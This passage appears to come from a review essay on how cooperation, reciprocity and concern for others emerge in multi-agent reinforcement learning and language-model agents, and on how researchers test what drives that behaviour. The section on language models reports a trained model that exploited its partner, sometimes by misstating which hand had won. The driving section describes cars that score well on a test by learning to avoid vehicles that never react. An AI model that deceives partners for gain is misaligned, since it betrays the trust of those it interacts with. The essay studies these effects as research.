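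The evidence for reciprocity in complex games is stronger for the imitators than for Baker's agents. Eccles and colleagues showed that responsive partners sustain cleaning in Clean Up. Baker's method also produced high returns in Clean Up and Harvest, but the total return doesn't show whether the agents were reciprocating. Uncertainty was central to reciprocity in the Prisoner's Dilemma but made no important difference in these two games, so sharing rewards during training may have been enough to make the agents cooperate.

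### Knowing who the partner is

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without reward sharing. Their selfish agents played 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas and could use the whole history of a game when choosing a move. Half the games were against another learner, and half were against a partner with randomly generated probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each possible result of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had.

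The agents learned to cooperate with each other, but ended up defecting if the researchers revealed who the partner was or removed the partners whose rules were random. As in Baker's experiments, uncertainty about the partner made agents attend to its behaviour.

Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation differently. Agents trained with varied partners learn to work out the rule a partner is following during a game and choose the best reply to it. This makes them vulnerable to extortion, in which a partner cooperates just enough that the agents still gain by cooperating, but keeps the larger share of the points. When the researchers trained two extorting agents against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating more.

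An agent that looks for the best reply to its partner is not playing tit-for-tat, even if it cooperates with other learners. If the partner always cooperates, the best reply is to defect every time, whereas tit-for-tat would cooperate. Testing the agent only against a constant defector would not reveal this difference.

Information about identity can also make exploitation easier. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) let 32 selfish learners choose their partners for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation became common when agents could see a partner's last action but not the partner's identity. When they could see both, fewer than 30 per cent of interactions ended in mutual cooperation. The figure rose above 50 per cent when agents could see the partner's last five or ten actions, and the effect of identity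 was no longer clear.

The researchers argue that identity makes the defectors' task easier than the cooperators'. A defector only has to learn to exploit the one agent it keeps choosing, while a popular cooperator must learn to retaliate against each of its several exploiters. When agents can see a longer record, they rely less on identity and can apply what they have learned about one defector to others that behave the same way.

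This contrasts with the human experiment in Clean Up, where players cleaned more when others could identify them. But those players could also see one another at work, and the agents modelled on them were penalised for cleaning less than average, unlike Son and colleagues' agents. Whether identity helps therefore seems to depend on what agents can learn about one another's behaviour and what they lose by acting badly.

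The same team also assigned partners at random within networks. Agents with more neighbours were more likely to end up defecting. An agent that keeps meeting the same few partners can learn that defection provokes retaliation, but this lesson is weaker if the next partner is likely to behave differently.

### Reputation systems

Indirect reciprocity can work in much larger groups if agents have public reputations. Whoever writes the reputation rules then has to decide whether an agent should lose its good reputation for refusing to help a partner with a bad one, a problem that Baker's agents may have struggled to solve for themselves.

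*Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) compared several approaches in a population of 500 selfish learners. Agents were paired at random to play single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each could see its own reputation and its partner's. A central system updated the reputations after each round using a fixed rule.

| Rule | Defects against a bad partner | Defects against a good partner | Cooperates with a bad partner | Cooperates with a good partner | What the population learned |
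|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Cooperation |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Cooperation |
| Image Score | Bad | Bad | Good | Good | Defection |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | Bad | Good | Defection |

The middle columns give the reputation an agent receives for each action. Under both successful rules, an agent can defect against a bad partner and keep a good reputation. Agents learned under these rules to cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. Cooperation spread quickly once enough agents did this, and fewer were needed under Stern Judging than under Simple Standing.

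Geng and colleagues did get cooperation under Image Score, but their simulated agents always defected against bad partners and only had to learn how to treat good ones. Chiva Gil's agents had to learn both. Under Image Score, refusing to help a bad partner damages an agent's own reputation, which probably explains why the learners in that population did not keep treating good and bad partners differently.

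In both studies, the researchers supplied the rule. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents learned both to assign reputations and to use them. Agents in groups of ten exchanged opinions with their neighbours in a network and met in random pairs. In a game where one agent could give up some reward to give another a larger one, they learned to cooperate much more than ordinary selfish learners did. The training objective included a term that pulled each agent's opinions towards its neighbours' average, although the paper describes the learning as driven entirely by the environment reward.

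Song and colleagues' agents learned rules that look strange beside the usual human ones. When everyone was connected to everyone else, agents tended to refuse a partner they had recently helped and help one they had recently refused. In a network with a few well-connected hubs, the agents on the periphery nearly always helped, but sometimes refused after a round of mutual help. Well-known rules in reputation theory mostly do the opposite, rewarding cooperation and punishing defection. The agents do cooperate and use reputation, but it would be misleading to say that they have learned to return help for help.

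### Language models

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning removes much of the resistance to defection that large language models might be expected to pick up from human writing. The researchers trained models from several families on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B, and on two games about dividing items. All of the models ended up playing greedily.

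In one of these games, Trust-and-Split, two players exchange messages and then each proposes how many coins to take. In each round, every coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other, depending on their private hands of rock, paper or scissors. The players do best overall by being honest about their hands and leaving the coins to whoever values them more. Greedy models reported their hands honestly but still tried to take all the coins.

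The team then used a method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to its "advantage", which is how much better things go than the agent expected. For player 1 at time t, Advantage Alignment replaces the advantage A₁(t) with:

A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k), summed over all earlier steps k

A₂(t) is the partner's advantage and β sets the strength of the added term. If things have recently gone well for player 1, the sum is positive and training favours actions that benefit the partner. If they have gone badly, the sum is negative and training favours actions that harm the partner. The reward is unchanged, but the learning rule contains something like reciprocity. With β set to zero, every run became greedy.

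The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split. "Shared reward" models trained on the sum of both players' rewards.

| Player | Partner | Player's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Shared reward | Shared reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Shared reward | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
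| Advantage Alignment | Shared reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The models trained with a shared reward did best among themselves and worst against greedy partners, as expected of unconditional cooperators. Those trained with Advantage Alignment missed some of the gains from cooperation but lost little to greedy partners. They also took somewhat more than an equal share from the unconditional cooperators, which a strict reciprocator would not do.

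When Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish model against a fixed Advantage Alignment model, the selfish model learned to cooperate. A selfish model trained against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which had no training for the game, instead learned to exploit its partner, sometimes by misstating which hand had won. But two of eight Advantage Alignment training runs still ended in greedy play, and the method needed access to the partner's advantages during training, though not afterwards. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language-model agents steered learning opponents towards cooperation in some games and towards being exploited in others.

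Some language models reciprocate without training on such games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after its partner defected. The figures for GPT-4o were 67.2 and 18.3 per cent. This behaviour may come from human text or from later training, so it is not evidence that agents learn to reciprocate by playing one another.

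Even a large gap between such percentages can mislead. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that models' choices depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's. If both players have been cooperating for several rounds, an agent that only repeats its last move will appear to reward its partner. With the agent's own last move held constant, four of the models did reciprocate, while Qwen tended to do the reverse.

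## How closely does the behaviour match what people do?

Most of the experiments described so far compare trained agents with other trained agents. To find out whether agents behave like people, researchers have run the same experiment on people and agents, compared agents' behaviour with recordings of human behaviour, and asked people who played with the agents what they thought of them. None of these methods can show what an agent is responding to. Researchers need tests of motive for that.

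The standards can also give conflicting results. In one driving study, the cars whose movements looked most human were at fault in more than twice as many crashes as cars whose movements looked less human.

### The same game for people and agents

The Clean Up experiment with human players is the most direct comparison. McKee and colleagues reported it in 2021, and Hughes and colleagues' 2025 account draws on the same experiment. The agents in it trained on this reward:

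r = r_env − α · max(c̄ − c_self, 0) − β · max(c_self − c̄, 0)

Here r_env is the environment reward, c_self is a running total of the agent's own cleaning, and c̄ is the group's average. A step of cleaning adds 1 to an agent's total, which keeps 97 per cent of its value from one step to the next. The formula has the same form as inequity aversion but compares cleaning instead of points. Each agent had its own weights, with α between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20, so the penalty for cleaning less than average was about 15 times the penalty for cleaning more than average by the same amount. The researchers interpret the larger penalty as a dislike of having a worse reputation than one's peers, and the smaller one as a dislike of being taken advantage of.

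At the rate these groups cleaned, an agent that never cleaned would lose several points per step under the larger penalty, while the average agent earned about one point every eight steps.

The experiment compared an identifiable condition with an anonymous one. In the identifiable condition, each human player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much everyone had cleaned. In the anonymous condition, all the other players were lavender and people saw only their own bar. The agents received everyone's cleaning record in the identifiable condition, but only the records of agents within nine squares in the anonymous condition.

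The 120 people played in 24 groups of five, with seven episodes in each condition. The researchers trained a separate population of 120 agents for each condition and tested the agents in groups of five. The table gives the averages, with the anonymous condition first.

| Measure | Agents | People | F, agents | F, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group return (points) | 339 → 604 | 982 → 1,227 | 2,030 | 89 |
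| Steps spent cleaning, whole group | 299 → 422 | 337 → 396 | 1,091 | 199 |
| Territoriality | 0.58 → 0.42 | 0.42 → 0.36 | 432 | 138 |
| Turn-taking | 0.56 → 0.75 | 0.58 → 0.62 | 758 | 29 |
| Evenness of cleaning over time | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.84 → 0.85 | 81 | 10 |

Territoriality measures whether players kept to separate parts of the river. With five players, the score is in effect 1 divided by the average number of players who used each square. In the identifiable condition, between two and three people used a typical square.

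All five measures moved in the same direction in agents and people. The first two are weak evidence for the model, because its reward penalises agents for cleaning too little, and more cleaning means more apples. But the reward has no term for where or when agents clean, so the changes in territoriality and turn-taking are predictions that the human data could have contradicted.

The F ratio for the effect of identifiability on turn-taking was about 26 times as large in agents as in people (758 against 29), but F doesn't measure the size of an effect. With two conditions, F is calculated by dividing the difference between them by its standard error and squaring the result. It is therefore larger when results vary less from episode to episode or when groups play more episodes. Playing twice as many episodes would roughly double F even if the difference stayed the same.

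F can be a misleading measure of effect size. Identifiability raised group return by 265 points in agents and 245 in people, yet F was 2,030 for agents and 89 for people, because the human groups' returns were much less consistent. Identifiability increased turn-taking by 0.19 in agents and 0.04 in people, a ratio of about five, but the ratio of the F values was 26 because F scales with the square of the increase.

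The human groups' turn-taking scores, 0.58 when anonymous and 0.62 when identifiable, are also close to chance. If each entry into the river were equally likely to be made by any of the five players, the score would average about 0.59. The increase of 0.04 could come from sharing the work a little more evenly, without anyone waiting for a turn. The agents scored 0.75, well above chance, so they learned something like a rotation. Human groups with higher turn-taking scores earned more, but the study's description of turn-taking as a human strategy seems too strong for averages this close to chance.

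Territoriality changes by more similar amounts, 0.16 in agents and 0.06 in people. Some of this change may result from the extra cleaning, since a group that cleans more covers more of the river and its members' paths overlap more.

In the human version of the game, episodes lasted 2,000 steps rather than 1,000, and apples could grow about twice as fast. The researchers changed the settings because people and agents react at different speeds, and they checked that both versions were social dilemmas. Because the settings differed, it is safer to compare the direction of a change than its size in points. Identifiability raised the agents' return by 78 per cent and people's by 25 per cent.

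The conditions also changed different things for agents and people. An agent's penalty depends on the group's average, so the agent doesn't need to know who cleaned. People had distinct colours and saw five bars showing everyone's work, and 94 per cent said they had paid attention to the bars. Their behaviour might have changed because others could identify them, or because they could see how much cleaning was normal. Showing people only the group's average would come closer to testing the mechanism in the agents' reward.

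The same people played in both conditions and adjusted within an hour or so, whereas the agents' results compare two populations trained separately from the start. With only one population per condition, the F ratios for agents don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

Running the same experiment on people and agents can show that both respond to a change in the same direction. But readers can easily miss when one group responds several times as strongly as the other, particularly if a report gives only test statistics. The comparison can also leave rival explanations untested. McKee's team compared people with one kind of agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents with a different social preference would have matched people equally well.

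### Driving against recorded traffic

Car makers and researchers have large collections of recorded human driving, which they can use instead of running a new experiment. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, published in June 2026, used recordings from Waymo, a self-driving car company. Each recorded scene lasts nine seconds and includes the road layout and the movements of cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

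The researchers first trained cars by self-play alone. A car earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. It earned nothing extra for driving the way people do.

To supply one, the team added an anchor, a second network trained to predict a human driver's next action. They trained it on 200 scenes, or 30 minutes of driving, and then froze it. The self-play policy then trained from scratch to minimise:

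L = L_RL + λ · Σ_a τ(a) · log(τ(a)/π(a))

L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning objective, written so that lower is better. τ(a) and π(a) are the probabilities of action a under the anchor and the policy, respectively, and λ is 0.075. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Training averages this divergence over the situations the car gets into.

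If the anchor gives an 80 per cent chance of braking and a 20 per cent chance of driving on, a policy with the same chances has a divergence of zero. The divergence rises to 0.19 if the policy brakes half the time, and to 1.36 if it brakes only 10 per cent of the time. The policy can still depart from the anchor when doing so earns enough reward, which is necessary because the anchor drove poorly by itself. In recorded traffic, the anchor reached its destination without a collision or leaving the road in only 37 per cent of scenes, compared with 97 per cent for the anchored policy.

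Unlike Coordinated Policy Optimization, this method adds no concern for others. Any considerate driving that results comes from imitating people and from avoiding crashes.

The main test put one trained car into 10,000 scenes it hadn't seen, while everyone else followed the recording. A collision counted as the car's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the car was moving towards it.

| Training | At fault (%) | Any collision (%) | Left the road (%) | Realism score |
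|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.680 |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.725 |
| Imitation alone, 52 days of recordings | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 0.755 |

Adding thirty minutes of human driving data to self-play training cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. But these anchored cars left the road more often, and collisions that weren't their fault rose from about 0.6 to 1.3 per cent. Both anchored and unanchored cars completed about 97 per cent of scenes without colliding or leaving the road. More human data made little further difference to at-fault collisions, which were 0.6 per cent with three hours and 0.8 per cent with thirty hours.

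### What "realistic" driving measures

The realism score in the table comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark for simulated traffic that compares simulated drives with the recording. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's three groups of measures. Kinematic measures cover speed and acceleration, interactive measures cover how road users move in relation to one another, and map measures cover whether they keep to the road.

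Chang's team had already anchored self-play to human driving, using a large model trained on the full Waymo dataset. Their cars earned an extra reward for each action that was likely under the model. The overall realism score was 0.741, compared with 0.710 for ordinary self-play and 0.766 for the best pure imitation model. Most of the improvement was in how the cars moved. The kinematic score rose from 0.327 to 0.411, while the interactive score, which has more to do with yielding, rose only from 0.751 to 0.779.

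The 2026 study also found that cars matched human drivers' paths more closely than their timing. Cars trained by self-play alone were on average 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the recorded driver's position along the road, but only 2.4 metres to one side. Anchoring reduced these errors to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. The unanchored cars were mostly driving too fast, finishing their trips in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for the anchored ones. The researchers attribute this to the discount factor, which makes an earlier arrival worth more, even when the time saved is too small for people to usually care about.

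The imitation model moved most like the recorded drivers but caused more crashes than the anchored cars, so a high realism score doesn't mean that a car drives well. Small errors can take an imitator into situations that its human examples never covered, whereas self-play gives a car a lot of practice at recovering from errors.

The score doesn't measure yielding either. The researchers' videos show the anchored cars leaving larger gaps, cutting in less and yielding at intersections, but the study doesn't report how often the cars yielded, or how often people did in the same scenes.

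### Recorded people don't react

The other drivers' movements in this test are replayed from recordings, so they reflect responses to the driver who was originally there. If the trained car pushes into a gap, the driver behind doesn't brake in response. If it stops to let someone through, the other driver may wait anyway, because that is what happened in the recording.

The collision rate also partly measures how closely the trained car matches the original driver, because the recorded traffic had adjusted to that driver and can't react to the trained car. A car that copies the driver's timing will usually find the road clear, while one that arrives three seconds early may hit someone who would have braked in real life. Some collisions are also unavoidable because, as the researchers point out, a recorded vehicle can drive into the back of the trained car.

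Their other experiments suggest that this affects the results. They selected the 200 scenes in which the car's path crossed other road users' paths most often. Against recordings, self-play cars were at fault in 4.9 per cent of runs, and cars anchored to 30 minutes of driving in 2.6 per cent. When the other vehicles instead followed a simple rule that made them slow down for a car ahead, the figures were 3.8 and 2.8 per cent. Anchoring still appeared to help, but less. Against recordings, the anchored cars also did no better in these scenes than the imitation model, which was at fault in 2.7 per cent of runs.

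The team also trained cars directly against the recordings. These cars were at fault in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of runs against recorded traffic, a lower rate than any of the anchored cars had, but they did worse when they met copies of themselves. A car can therefore do very well on the test against recorded traffic by learning to avoid vehicles that never react.

### A pedestrian and a vehicle

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment in which 96 people played a short crossing game in pairs and could react to each other. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle on straight paths that crossed, and each could only change speed. The experiment recorded 3,456 encounters of about six seconds each.

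Each player started with 50 points and lost about 17 for every second spent speeding up or slowing down, until those 50 were gone. Whoever crossed first gained 50. If they collided, both lost their remaining points. The vehicle's player then lost another 100, and the pedestrian's player another 150. The incentives resemble those of the two cars at the one-lane bridge.

The team sorted the encounters by the two players' combined score. Without a collision, this score is 150 minus the points they lost by changing speed, so in a "good" encounter they settled who went first with little change of speed. In encounters that scored in the top third of the possible range, the players' combined time changing speed was typically less than about two seconds. One sped up and crossed while the other kept a steady speed and let them through.

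Yang's team then calculated each player's SVO angle at every moment. They report that in good encounters the two angles quickly came to add up to about 90 degrees, which they call "value alignment", with one player's selfishness matched by the other's altruism. In middling encounters, the sum fell below 90 as both players tried to go first, then recovered. In collisions, it stayed below 90.

But the angle comes from the players' speeds, and not from choices about how to divide points. It is the angle whose tangent is r_other/r_self, where:

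r_other = exp(other player's average speed so far)

r_self = exp(own average speed so far) · exp(own current speed − typical speed)

The formula doubles the pedestrian's speeds to make them comparable with the vehicle's. Two angles between 0 and 90 degrees add up to 90 exactly when their tangents multiply to 1. Multiplying the two players' tangents cancels the average speeds and leaves only the current ones. The sum is therefore 90 degrees whenever one player moves faster than the typical speed by as much as the other moves slower.

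This is a reasonable description of one person yielding while the other goes, but it is weak evidence of how much either person values the other's outcome. A pedestrian who slows down only to avoid losing 150 points gets a high, "altruistic" angle. Two players who both keep to the typical speed also have angles that sum to 90 degrees, even though they may be about to collide.

A trained agent could also be compared with other patterns in the human data. In good encounters, it became clear early who would cross first. The player who started closer or faster usually went first. When the starting positions and speeds were balanced, the vehicle went first more often, which makes sense because the pedestrian had more to lose. People seem to have used these differences to settle the order.

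The researchers trained two reinforcement-learning agents on the same game. One agent's reward was based on its own score, its progress and the predicted chance of a collision. The other agent's reward also included terms based on the human data. The researchers describe these terms as encoding social norms.

| | Task reward | Task reward with norm terms |
|---|---|---|
| Average collision probability after training | About 0.15 | About 0.05 |
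| Sum of the two SVO angles | About 75° | About 90° |
| Penalty weight for missing a sum of 90° | None | 0.020 |
| Weight on the two players' combined expected score | None | 0.010 |
| Penalty weight for predicted collisions | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| Reward weight for making progress | 0.035 | 0.025 |

The norm agent's sum of 90 degrees was expected, because its reward penalised any other value. The task-reward agent's 75 degrees is more informative. It shows that an agent trained mainly for its own score moved more aggressively than people do in good encounters, even though crashes carried a large penalty.

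The difference in collisions is harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues tuned each agent's reward separately. The norm agent ended up with twice the penalty for predicted collisions and less reward for making progress, and either change could make an agent more careful. Yang and colleagues say that the comparison isolates the effect of the norm terms, but it doesn't separate that effect from these two changes. An agent with the same two weights and no norm terms would show how much the norms contributed. Neither agent played against people, only against other trained policies, some of which imitated human players.

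The team did test other agents with 24 new participants. The agents were small networks trained to copy the decisions of a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When that model's instructions had included the principles drawn from the human data, the agent and its human partner together scored 43 per cent more than two people playing each other.

The pair coordinated well, but they behaved differently from two people. Human pairs often hesitated or crashed, and an agent that matched them closely would do so too. Networks trained to imitate the human recordings also scored lower than this agent when the policies played one another. Researchers therefore have to decide which recorded behaviour an agent should match. Yang's team chose the successful encounters, while the Waymo score compares cars with whatever the recorded drivers did.

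### What people think of the agents

Two agents can earn a person the same number of points but leave very different impressions. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) studied this in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* using Coins, the game in which a player who takes a coin of the other player's colour gains 1 point and the other loses 2. Psychologists have found that people quickly judge others on warmth (whether they have good intentions) and competence (whether they can carry them out).

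The researchers trained agents by self-play with the weighted SVO sum at either 0 or 45 degrees. At 45 degrees, taking the partner's coin is worth 0.71 − 1.41, or about −0.7, so the agent learns not to take it. They also made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing half of its actions with random ones. The four resulting agents played with 501 people over three studies.

In the first two studies, each person played 12 one-minute games, rated the agent after every game and said after every second game which of the last two agents they preferred. To test what people would do, the third study had each of its 301 participants play one game with one agent, rate it, and then choose whether to play again with that agent or alone. The payoffs in the last two studies were 2 points higher for every outcome, so nobody could lose points.

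People noticed the difference in SVO. In the third study, they gave the 45-degree agents an average warmth rating of 2.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.79 for the selfish ones. They also rated the clumsy agents as less competent, at 1.95 compared with 2.75 for the others.

Warmth predicted whether people chose to play with the agent again. Each extra point of warmth multiplied the odds by 2.1, which would turn a 50 per cent chance into about 68 per cent. Competence made no clear difference. Warmth still mattered when the analysis included the participant's score, and it was a stronger predictor than the score. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds by 2.27 for warmth and by 1.47 for the score.

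In the first two studies, people tended to prefer agents that seemed less competent. One reason may be that a skilful selfish partner takes more of your coins than a clumsy one, and people did prefer the clumsy selfish agent to the steady one. But the preference remained after controlling for warmth and score, and the researchers do not settle on an explanation.

In their comments, many participants expressed anger at the selfish agents and guilt about the 45-degree agents. One person wrote that a cautious agent's behaviour "made them seem easy to pick on".

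The warmth rating may have predicted people's choices partly because it was a better guide to future earnings than their score. During the games, participants saw the last three coins collected and no running total, so they may not have known how well they were doing. Their score in a one-minute game also depended on where the coins happened to appear. A participant who had watched an agent leave their coins alone could reasonably expect to do well with it again, even after a poor score. The study therefore doesn't show that people will give up points for a kinder partner.

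Researchers could test whether people value warmth for its own sake by showing them exactly what they had earned with each agent and letting them choose between a warm partner and one that earned them more.

Participants' impressions also can't show whether an agent behaves like a person, because participants played these games only with agents. The 45-degree agents had the same reason to leave a participant's coins alone no matter how often the participant took theirs. In Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr's public-goods experiment, by contrast, about half the people gave less when others gave less. An agent may therefore seem warm partly because it tolerates treatment that many people would not accept.

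## How can one test what a helpful-looking policy responds to?

Designers can train an agent to leave its partner's coins alone by rewarding it for the partner's points or by penalising it for being ahead. A person playing a one-minute game with the agent might not be able to tell which method they used.

The same behaviour can have many causes. In Clean Up, for example, agents have cleaned the river under at least five quite different training rewards, and what would make an agent stop cleaning depends on which reward it was trained with.

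| What the training reward counts | Why cleaning pays | A change that should reduce cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Others' points as well as the agent's own | Others eat more apples | Apples become worthless to the others |
| A penalty for being ahead ("guilt") | The agent's lead shrinks | The agent falls behind the others |
| A penalty for cleaning less than average | The agent catches up with the average | The others stop cleaning |
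| A penalty for being more or less "nice" than an innovator | The agent matches the innovator | The innovator stops cleaning |
| Only the agent's own points, in a group of imitators | The imitators follow it to the river | Selfish agents replace the imitators |

Eccles and colleagues ran the test in the bottom row, and cleaning soon fell.

The table describes what each reward favours, but the network never receives the reward formula as input, so a trained policy may respond to something simpler. If a dirty river always meant during training that cleaning would increase their reward, all five agents could learn to head for the river whenever it looks dirty, and they would keep doing so even when cleaning no longer increased their reward. Identifying which reward shaped a policy is therefore a different task from identifying which features of a situation the policy uses.

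The agent also has to be able to notice the change. A researcher can make apples worthless to the other players by editing a number in the program, but the agent would still see the same coloured squares. If it kept cleaning, the researcher could not tell from that whether it cared about the others' apples.

### Raising the cost of help

Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, proposed testing motives by making it harder to help. Their example is someone who volunteers at a charity to impress a date. One could send the date to work elsewhere, or lengthen the shifts, and see whether the volunteer still turns up. Researchers use a similar method with animals. They might require 2 responses for a reward, then 4, 8, 16 and 32, and measure the animal's motivation by the point at which it gives up.

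The test for agents draws on studies of toddlers by the psychologists Felix Warneken, Michael Tomasello and others. They examined whether a child would help an adult when helping meant giving something up, such as leaving a fun toy to fetch an object.

In Mao's version, a tall agent and a short agent pick fruit. The tall one can reach both trees and shrubs and can eat any fruit, but it can't tell red fruit from yellow. The short one can digest only yellow fruit. It can't reach the trees or tell them from shrubs, and only 30 per cent of its attempts to pick from a shrub succeed. To give the short agent the help it needs, the tall one relies on its signals to know which fruit to pick. The tall agent doesn't otherwise depend on the short one, so it has no selfish reason to keep the short one well fed.

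The researchers counted a helping event when three things happened in order:

1. The short agent tried to take a yellow fruit and failed.
2. The tall agent picked that fruit and dropped it.
3. The short agent picked it up and ate it.

The red fruit grew at the bottom of the map and the yellow fruit at the top, with a strip of desert between them where nothing grew. The tall agent couldn't eat while it crossed, so helping meant giving up time for eating. The desert was 0, 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 15 squares wide during training, and 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20 in the tests. Most of the test widths were therefore new to the agents, and the largest were wider than any in training. The networks no longer learned during the tests, but they had a memory that let them adjust to each episode.

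Mao's team trained three tall agents with the guilt penalty from Hughes and colleagues' 2018 formula, weighted at 0.75 for agent A, 0.5 for agent B and 0.25 for agent C. The short agents were selfish. As the desert widened, agent A consistently helped more than agent B, and agent C stopped helping.

The researchers had set two conditions for saying that one agent behaves more morally than another: its helping should be less sensitive to cost, and it should still adapt to cost when nothing moral is at stake. Without the second condition, an agent that ignores cost in everything it does would count as more moral. They tested only the first condition, and they draw no conclusion about the agents' moral cognition. They also thought the tall agents would probably behave the same if the short agent were absent. If they are right, the tall agents had learned a routine that happens to feed a partner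 and were not responding to the partner's presence.

The experiment has other limits. There was only one agent at each weight, so some of the difference between A and B could come from chance in training. None of the three was completely selfish, so there is no measure of how often a "helping event" happens by accident. The agents could see only nine squares ahead, so a tall agent on the far side of a wide desert had to remember or guess that someone there needed help. And because the tall agent can eat yellow fruit too, it could in principle cross once and stay. The width of the desert would then hardly affect how much it gave up for each later act of help.

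### What the test measures

The reward formula predicts the order of the three agents. While the tall agent is ahead, its reward is

r_tall − β · (r_tall − r_short) = (1 − β) · r_tall + β · r_short

where β is the weight on guilt. Suppose an act of help costs the tall agent c points and gives the short one b. It pays when (1 − β) · c is less than β · b, or in other words when

c / b < β / (1 − β)

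| Agent | β | Most it should give up per point of benefit | SVO angle with the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 3 | 72° |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 45° |
| C | 0.25 | 1/3 | 18° |

The last column gives the angle at which an agent with the weighted SVO sum would accept the same price.

These limits can be converted into desert widths. Suppose the tall agent normally eats a fruit every five steps, so that it forgoes 2w/5 fruits on a return trip across a desert w squares wide. If it hands over one fruit per trip, helping is worthwhile for agent A up to a width of 7 squares, for B up to 2, and for C only when there is no desert. If it hands over three fruits per trip, the maximum widths rise to 22, 7 and 2.

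These figures ignore the smoothing of rewards over time, which makes the penalty for being ahead much larger, as in Clean Up. By Mao and colleagues' formula, agent C's penalties for eating one fruit would add up to about 10 points if it stayed ahead throughout, while the fruit itself is worth 1 point. Even C would then do better to stop eating, so it would lose nothing by giving up fruit. Since C didn't help when helping meant giving up fruit, either the program scaled the totals down or C had learned something other than the best policy for its reward. The predicted order of the agents is more reliable than the figures.

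So the test largely recovers a number that the researchers had put in. This adds little to what was known about the agents, just as it is no surprise when an agent at 30 degrees cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But it is a useful check on the test, which should give a higher reading for an agent designed to have a stronger concern for others before anyone trusts it elsewhere. The test would be more useful with policies whose rewards are unknown, or with people. Putting three agents in the right order is only the start of calibration, however. Researchers would also need to work out how much fruit an agent gives up to cross each width of desert and check whether the agents stop helping near the predicted limits.

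Even a correct reading would not show what kind of concern an agent has. While agent A is ahead, it will give up as many points to help as an agent at 72 degrees that values the other player's points. Once A falls behind, its guilt term vanishes and it has no reason to give up any points, whereas the 72-degree agent's reason to help is unchanged. Varying how many points helping takes would not distinguish the two agents unless the test also varied who is ahead.

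An agent that is less sensitive to what it gives up probably does not always behave better, either. Agent A's reward favours giving up almost three fruits so that the short agent can have one, and many people would call that a poor way of helping because it leaves the pair with less to eat.

### Other ways to separate the causes

Researchers can also change the partner, the training or the setting. Each change tests a different explanation.

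| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in partners that follow fixed rules | That the agent reacts to how its partner behaves, if it treats them all alike | Whether it gives any weight to the partner's outcome |
| Remove the beneficiary | That the agent helps only when someone gains, if it carries on | Whether it carries on from habit or for its own benefit |
| Train a selfish control | That the behaviour needs a social reward, if the control behaves the same way | What either agent responds to |
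| Use unfamiliar partners and settings | That the behaviour carries over to new company, if it breaks down | Why it works, if it does |
| Inspect the network | That the policy uses a piece of information, if altering it changes nothing | Which reward produced the policy |

Baker's constant cooperator and constant defector are fixed partners of this kind, and they can expose an agent that is nice to everybody.

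In several of these games the helper also benefits from helping, so removing the beneficiary is not a decisive test. A player left alone in Clean Up, for example, still needs a clean river to eat. A better test keeps the partner in place but makes it visibly unable to benefit. In Mao's game, for instance, the short agent could lose the ability to digest anything. If the agent has never met such a partner, though, it may keep helping only because the situation is new to it. Including such partners in training would teach it to distinguish them from partners who can benefit, but then passing the test would mainly show that the training had worked.

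Selfish controls have already changed the interpretation of some results. Pal and colleagues' cars kept to the right and obeyed traffic signals without any social reward, so the same behaviour in cars with a social reward is not evidence that the reward caused it. In the fruit-picking game, a tall agent with β set to zero would have been the selfish control.

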